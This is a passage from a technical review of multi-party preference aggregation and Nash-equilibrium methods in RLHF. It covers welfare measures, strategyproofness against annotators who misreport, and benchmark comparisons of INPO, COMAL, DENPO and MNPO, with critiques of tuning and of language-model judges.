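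The fallback matters because Bradley-Terry comparisons do not determine a reward's zero point. Adding 10 to every value in the table changes none of the preferences, but it makes A the choice under Nash welfare, since 11 × 10.1 is greater than 10.7 × 10.35. Zhong and colleagues fix the added constant in advance and acknowledge that a different one could change the policy. The constant cancels under Nash bargaining, which subtracts each party's fallback from its value. Developers could use each party's value under the reference policy as its fallback.

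The option that maximises Nash welfare does not depend on the units of each party's reward, because multiplying one party's values by ten multiplies every option's product by ten. The same change can alter the utilitarian choice. If party 2's values in the table were ten times larger, C would have the highest average instead of A.

### What explicit aggregation needs from the data

All three measures need a dataset that records which party made each comparison. Zhong and colleagues assume Bradley-Terry preferences and rewards that are linear in d known features. They also assume that the parties' rewards differ along only r underlying directions, which lets the learner use one party's comparisons to improve its estimates for the others. Their algorithm is pessimistic, scoring each policy by its lowest plausible welfare given the data.

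With m parties and n comparisons from each, the chosen policy's welfare falls short of the best possible by at most about

C · √((r² + d · r² · log d / m + log(m/δ)) / n)

Here δ is the allowed probability of failure. The shared structure helps when there are many more parties than r². The constant C measures how well each party's data cover the best policy. The data must vary every feature, but they don't have to cover every deviation from the best policy, because this method has no opponent.

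When preferences may be cyclic, Zhong and colleagues average the parties' preference functions with equal weights and look for a maximal lottery. Finding one again means solving a game, so the theorem requires unilateral coverage, and its error bound grows with the number of possible responses. A party doesn't gain influence by supplying more comparisons, as it would under ordinary pooling.

In a simulation with 24 parties in three groups, the method using Nash welfare came closer to the best policy than learning each party's reward separately did. A single pooled reward model remained well short of the best policy as the data grew, even when every party had equal weight. The simulation matched the method's assumptions and used only nine responses per prompt, so it shows that discarding party labels can make the policy worse, but not how the method would work on language models.

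### Parties that misreport

These methods assume honest feedback, but a party may gain by misreporting. In Vojnović's example with an averaged reference and raw rewards, the outer parties can change the result from y0 to y1 by reporting slightly more than double their true rewards. Lowering β has the same effect. Vojnović points out that each party may be the only one able to see its own reward model, so the others might not notice the misreporting.

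Using win rates limits the gain from exaggeration, but parties can still gain by lying about their rankings. In the earlier colour example, pooled RLHF picks red because it follows the Borda rule that Halpern and colleagues describe. If two of the three people who prefer blue falsely rank green above red, blue wins.

Annotators can manipulate Nash learning too. In the earlier example of three annotators, suppose annotator 2 really ranks B first, A second and C last. A then beats both alternatives, so the unpenalised Nash policy always answers A. If annotator 2 reports B, C, A instead, the preferences form the cycle in that example, and the policy gives each response a third of the time. If annotator 2 values B at 1, A at 0.2 and C at 0, lying raises the average value they get from 0.2 to 0.4.

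*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the utilitarian method of Zhong and colleagues has the same problem. In the worst case, one dishonest party can reduce average welfare from nearly the highest possible level to nearly zero by exaggerating its preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

A method is strategyproof if no party can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with m parties, any such method can achieve as little as 1/m of the best possible welfare. Their proof treats training as an election. By a classical theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or choose only between two fixed options. Following one voter can fail everyone else, and choosing between two fixed options can exclude every good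 option.

The proposed method is therefore only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each party values each feature, then takes the median across parties for each feature. A party already above the median cannot move it by exaggerating how much it values that feature. The method is also pessimistic.

If each party supplies n comparisons, the most a party can gain by lying then shrinks as 1/√n, provided its data cover all policies well. The bound on the loss of welfare has one term that falls as the number of parties, m, grows and another proportional to m/√n. With ten times as many parties, each must supply about a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant.

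The theorem also assumes that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently. This is a strong assumption for text, since an answer cannot be both very short and very detailed. The median must also be close to the average across parties, because average welfare depends on that average.

Payments are another way to discourage misreporting. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) proves that without them, groups can usually gain by misreporting their preferences when developers maximise total welfare. A group can understate how much it likes a response it values only moderately, so that the model produces the group's preferred responses more often.

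A standard payment rule charges each party for the loss its participation causes the others. In the welfare table, the utilitarian choice is A, but without party 1 it would be C. Party 1's participation therefore reduces party 2's welfare by 0.35, and party 1 pays that amount, leaving it a net benefit of 0.65. If it misreported to obtain B, it would pay 0.10 and keep only 0.60, so it does better by reporting honestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many real applications.

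Cai and colleagues also list a 2025 method by Hao and Duan, which collects feedback over time and gives more weight to annotators who prove accurate. This weighting can reward honesty when there is a correct answer to check against, but not when the parties want different things.

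## Do equilibrium-trained models do better in experiments?

Most methods that keep each party's preferences separate have been tested only in simulations or on very small models. The larger experiments usually train one model on one source of preferences. In the five studies below, Nash-trained models mostly score higher than DPO-trained models on tests of chat quality. The lead varies greatly with the judge and the tuning, and none of the studies shows that it comes from handling cyclic preferences.

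| Nash method | Base model | Source of preferences | Main rivals | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | T5X-L | Preference model | RLHF | PaLM 2 Large |
| INPO | Llama-3-8B | Reward model or preference model | Iterative DPO, SPPO | GPT-4 Turbo |
| COMAL | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B | Average of two reward models | DPO, IPO, iterative IPO, INPO | The same average, and GPT-4 |
| DENPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Reward model | XPO, INPO | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo |
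| MNPO | Gemma-2-9B | One or three reward models | DPO, SimPO, SPPO, INPO | GPT-5 mini |

Iterative DPO and iterative IPO collect new responses from the current model before each round. XPO adds deliberate exploration to DPO, and SimPO removes DPO's reference policy.

### The original summarisation study

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback", which introduced NLHF, tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. The paper trained a preference model and a reward model of equal size on 92,820 human comparisons. On held-out comparisons, the preference model reached about 78% accuracy and the reward model about 76%. The paper then trained an RLHF policy on the reward model and several other policies on the preference model, for 10,000 steps each. PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model, compared the policies' summaries.

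| Opponent during training | Win rate against the RLHF policy |
|---|---|
| Current policy (self-play) | 48.9% |
| Mixture, weight 0.125 on the reference | 59.8% |
| Mixture, weight 0.25 | 51.9% |
| Mixture, weight 0.375 | 56.1% |
| Mixture, weight 0.5 | 50.1% |
| Mixture, weight 0.75 | 28.4% |
| Reference policy only | 14.8% |

Self-play roughly tied with RLHF, and the best mixture clearly beat RLHF. The sampling error is at most 2.3 percentage points, but results for neighbouring weights differ by more than that without a clear trend, so chance differences between training runs may also affect them. The policy with weight 0.125 was also the best according to the preference model used in training, so the researchers could have picked it without using PaLM 2.

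The policy trained only against the reference beat the reference 94% of the time but lost to every other trained policy. The researchers suggest that it overfitted to that one opponent, which supports using an opponent that changes during training.

They did not present the study as proof that NLHF is better. The two approaches used different learned models, so a more accurate preference model could explain part of the result.

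### Scores on chat benchmarks

Later studies mostly use the public benchmarks AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical problems. On Arena-Hard, a language model compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. The scores are win rates in per cent.

The main experiment in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* separates the effect of the training method from the effect of the label source. Every method started from the same instruction-tuned model.

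| Method | Labels from | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 |

INPO beat iterative DPO by a large margin with either source of labels. The margin was smaller in a second experiment that started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through RLHF. In that experiment, INPO scored 41.8 on AlpacaEval and iterative DPO scored 35.4.

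Nan and colleagues trained each configuration three times, which gives a better idea of how much results vary by chance. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

| Method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o mini | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.8 | 28.6 | 36.4 |
| XPO | 47.1 ± 1.5 | 40.8 ± 0.6 | 45.3 ± 2.6 |
| INPO, default step size | 53.7 ± 0.4 | 45.8 ± 0.5 | 50.8 ± 1.9 |
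| DENPO, default step size | 52.0 ± 1.3 | 44.3 ± 0.8 | 50.7 ± 2.1 |
| DENPO, eight times the step size | 58.3 ± 1.0 | 47.9 ± 1.5 | 55.1 ± 2.2 |

INPO beats XPO on all three measures. DENPO does slightly worse than INPO at the default step size and better only when its step size is larger.

Wu and colleagues report smaller differences on Gemma-2-9B. The heterogeneous version of MNPO used three reward models, one for each policy.

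| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.15 | 44.97 |
| DPO | 54.35 | 45.63 |
| SimPO | 55.16 | 45.04 |
| SPPO | 55.97 | 43.89 |
| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 |
| MNPO, past checkpoints | 57.27 | 52.26 |
| Heterogeneous MNPO, ArmoRM policy | 57.63 | 50.93 |
| Heterogeneous MNPO, Skywork policy | 56.01 | 50.34 |
| Heterogeneous MNPO, Athene policy | 59.64 | 51.17 |

One of the three heterogeneous policies has the highest AlpacaEval score, while another scores slightly below INPO. When Wu and colleagues used two players instead of three, the average AlpacaEval scores ranged from 54.3 to 55.7, all below INPO's. Adding the third player raised the scores by 1.8 to 3.9 points, but it also added another reward model, so the gain may come from better information about quality.

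Wu and colleagues also point out that MNPO outperforms some much larger models. This is weak evidence for the training method, because Gemma-2-9B already scored 50.15 on AlpacaEval before MNPO training, compared with 29.44 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

### Labels that cannot form a cycle

In the version of MNPO that uses past checkpoints, all labels come from one scalar reward model, ArmoRM, so they cannot form a cycle. MNPO's gains are therefore not evidence that it handles cyclic preferences better, although Wu and colleagues attribute the gains partly to non-transitive preferences.

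The heterogeneous version doesn't change this, because each player still gets its labels from one scalar reward model. The same objection applies to DENPO and to the INPO model trained on reward-model labels. That INPO model already led iterative DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval, so most of INPO's advantage needs another explanation.

COMAL's labels come from an average of two Bradley-Terry models, which Liu and colleagues chose to imitate diverse annotators. The majorities under this average still cannot form a cycle. Let d₁ and d₂ be the two models' reward differences between responses y and y'. The average preference for y is

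½ · σ(d₁) + ½ · σ(d₂)

The average preference for y is above one half exactly when d₁ + d₂ is positive. For example, if one model favours y by 3 and the other favours y' by 1, the average is 61%. The majority therefore prefers whichever response has the higher sum of the two rewards, and the unpenalised equilibrium is the response with the highest sum.

Only the summarisation study and the INPO runs with a preference model used labels that could contain cycles, and neither study measured whether they did. Replacing the reward model with a preference model raised INPO's AlpacaEval score by 5.0 points and iterative DPO's by 0.2, but on Arena-Hard iterative DPO gained more, 5.4 points compared with INPO's 3.1. Only the AlpacaEval result fits the idea that INPO makes better use of cyclic preferences. The gains may also come from the preference model being more accurate than the reward model.

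### Fresh responses and the KL penalty

A model that keeps generating new responses during training gets feedback on its current mistakes, whether or not the training aims for an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ordinary IPO on responses from the starting model, and another with iterative IPO over six rounds of new responses. Both runs made about one pass through the same prompts. Iterative IPO won 79% of comparisons judged by the training labeller and also scored higher when GPT-4 judged.

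| Base model and test | IPO | Iterative IPO | INPO | COMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AlpacaEval | 48.7 | 50.6 | 51.6 | 53.5 |
| Llama, Arena-Hard | 38.9 | 43.8 | 41.0 | 41.3 |
| Qwen, AlpacaEval | 33.4 | 42.9 | 39.8 | 42.2 |
| Qwen, Arena-Hard | 53.2 | 64.5 | 62.2 | 63.0 |

Iterative IPO is a form of self-play, so this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of new responses from that of a changing opponent. Iterative DPO is a better control because it uses new responses to maximise a reward. INPO's lead over it must come from something other than new responses, such as the squared loss or the choice of settings.

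The KL penalty toward a fixed reference accounts for little of that lead. Without the penalty, INPO is the same method as iterative IPO. In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, removing the penalty lowered the AlpacaEval score from 37.6 to 35.4 with reward-model labels, still well above iterative DPO's 28.3, and from 42.6 to 41.6 with preference-model labels.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, however, their iterative IPO with tuned settings outscored INPO, which penalises distance from a fixed reference model, on three of the four GPT-4 measures in the table. The benefit of that penalty is therefore small and may depend on the setup.

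### Tuning

Differences in tuning could explain several of the reported leads. INPO's developers tried five step sizes for their own method, but ran iterative DPO and SPPO from public code and report no similar search for either. Wu and colleagues tried six values for each of two checkpoint weights and five for the step size, but ran INPO with its published settings, which came from experiments on Llama. They write that the best settings vary between base models, so INPO may have been at a disadvantage on Gemma.

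In Nan and colleagues' experiments, INPO's AlpacaEval score with GPT-4o mini as judge ranged from 30.2 to 53.7 across four step sizes. This range is far larger than any gap between the best versions of two trained methods in these studies. Nan and colleagues tried the same four step sizes for INPO and DENPO but describe no search for XPO, so their comparison of the two Nash methods is fairer than their comparison with XPO. However, they identified the best step sizes from the final benchmark scores, which tends to overstate how well the selected versions perform.

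DENPO also uses about 16 GPU-hours per round, compared with INPO's 7. To check whether this explained the gain, Nan and colleagues continued one INPO run to six rounds, bringing its total to 46 GPU-hours, close to DENPO's 48. INPO's score fell to 45.6, while DENPO scored 57.9. INPO's best checkpoint during that run scored 54.0, so extra computing time alone doesn't explain DENPO's lead.

Liu and colleagues tuned DPO, IPO, iterative IPO and INPO over the same range of penalty strengths, but the comparison with DPO is still uneven because DPO had one round of training and COMAL had eighteen. On Llama, they also made COMAL's updates fifty times more conservative after the sixth round, when INPO and iterative IPO had begun to deteriorate. They tested those two methods with either the weak or the strong setting throughout, but not with the same switch. On Qwen, every method kept one setting and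 COMAL still beat INPO and iterative IPO according to the training labeller, so the switch cannot explain all of COMAL's advantage.

None of the five studies compares a Nash method with equally tuned iterative DPO, and the four later ones also omit PPO, the standard algorithm for maximising a learned reward in RLHF. The summarisation study comes closest to an even comparison, because its RLHF policy also learned from its own new responses and the researchers tried five KL weights for it. They tried four for the Nash methods, plus a range of mixture weights.

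### Judges, response length and chance

When judged by the labeller used in its training, COMAL beat iterative IPO in 60% of comparisons on Llama and 57% on Qwen. With GPT-4 as judge, iterative IPO scored higher on three of the four measures in the earlier table. COMAL may have learned preferences that its labeller has but GPT-4 doesn't, or even the labeller's errors. Liu and colleagues offer other explanations for the Arena-Hard result on Llama. They evaluated iterative IPO at its best checkpoint but COMAL at its last, and the benchmark compares every model with a single fixed opponent, whereas COMAL is designed to do well against any opponent.

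The size of MNPO's lead also depends on the judge, although the order of the three methods doesn't.

| Judge | DPO | INPO | MNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 48.3 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.9 | 47.8 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.0 | 56.2 | 57.2 |

MNPO leads INPO by 4.8 points with the oldest judge and by only 1.0 with GPT-5 mini. Because the judges agree, the lead is less likely to come from a quirk of one judge, but all three are from OpenAI and may be biased towards the same styles.

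These averages come from three runs, and the MNPO and INPO scores with GPT-5 mini varied by less than 0.1 points between runs. The untrained starting model's scores also varied, which suggests that Wu and colleagues repeated the evaluation but not the training. When Nan and colleagues repeated the training, AlpacaEval scores had standard deviations of 0.4 to 3.1 points. MNPO's 1.2-point lead over INPO in the main results could therefore disappear with another training run.

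Response length could also distort these comparisons, because language-model judges often favour longer answers and self-play training can lengthen a model's responses, as it did with SPPO. MNPO leads INPO by 1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for length, and by 4.2 points on Arena-Hard, where the scores reported for MNPO are uncorrected. Longer answers could explain the larger lead on Arena-Hard, but so could a real improvement on technical questions. The results tables for INPO and MNPO don't show which explanation is right, because they don't include response lengths.

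### Mathematics and general knowledge

Wu and colleagues tested whether MNPO also improves performance in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, MNPO solved one of the 30 problems (3.33%), while the starting model and all the baselines solved none. One of the three heterogeneous policies also solved one problem, and the other two solved none. A single problem cannot establish the superior ability to handle complex mathematics that Wu and colleagues infer from this result.

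MNPO's average over four mathematics and coding tests is 1.0 points higher than INPO's, and that AIME problem accounts for 0.83 of those points. On seven tests of knowledge, instruction-following and common sense, MNPO leads by an average of 0.83 points, of which 0.79 come from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The GPQA scores are consistent with a 198-question test, which would make MNPO's lead there about eleven questions. On the other tests, the two methods score about the same.

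The other studies also found little change in general ability. INPO averaged 60.0 on six academic tests, compared with 58.8 for iterative DPO and 55.5 for the starting model. When training began from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, INPO averaged 57.9, compared with 57.8 for the starting model.

COMAL helped preserve some of Llama's abilities. One round of DPO lowered Llama's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, from 66.4 to 51.0, while COMAL lowered it only to 63.3. Iterative IPO scored nearly as high, at 62.6, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on reaching an equilibrium. On Qwen, none of the methods lowered the score.

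### Disagreement, exploitability and fixed data

The summarisation study used preferences from real annotators, but it pooled them into one model and did not test how well the policy served people who disagreed. Wu and colleagues say their tests cover heterogeneous annotators, but these annotators were three reward models. In all five studies, language models or reward models judged the final policies. A higher score therefore doesn't show that a policy would satisfy a broader range of people.

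Liu and colleagues measured exploitability directly in their artificial game with three responses. For language models, they and the summarisation researchers compared every policy with every other. COMAL and the best Nash-MD policy each beat every rival in its own study, according to that study's main judge. But none of those rivals was trained specifically to beat the finished model, so an opponent that was could still do much better against it.

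AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard provide even less information about exploitability, because each uses only one fixed opponent.

The experiments also don't test the theory of learning an equilibrium from a fixed dataset. Every Nash method trained on newly generated responses, though MNPO used logged responses in its first round. None of the five studies varied how well the original preference data covered possible deviations, which is the critical condition in the offline theorems. Other studies may have tested this.

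### Use in released models

The models trained in these studies are research models with at most about nine billion parameters. Wu and colleagues name InstructGPT, Claude and Gemini as widely deployed systems built with Bradley-Terry RLHF. They also cite DeepSeek-R1 as a model trained with GRPO, a more recent algorithm for maximising rewards. None of the five papers identifies a released commercial model trained toward a Nash equilibrium. A company may still have trained one in 2025 or 2026, since companies don't always publish their training objectives.

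Computing requirements alone need not prevent adoption. Liu and colleagues report that a round of COMAL requires the same amount of computing, to within a few per cent, as a round of the other iterative methods they tested, and developers can add it to an existing training system with few changes.
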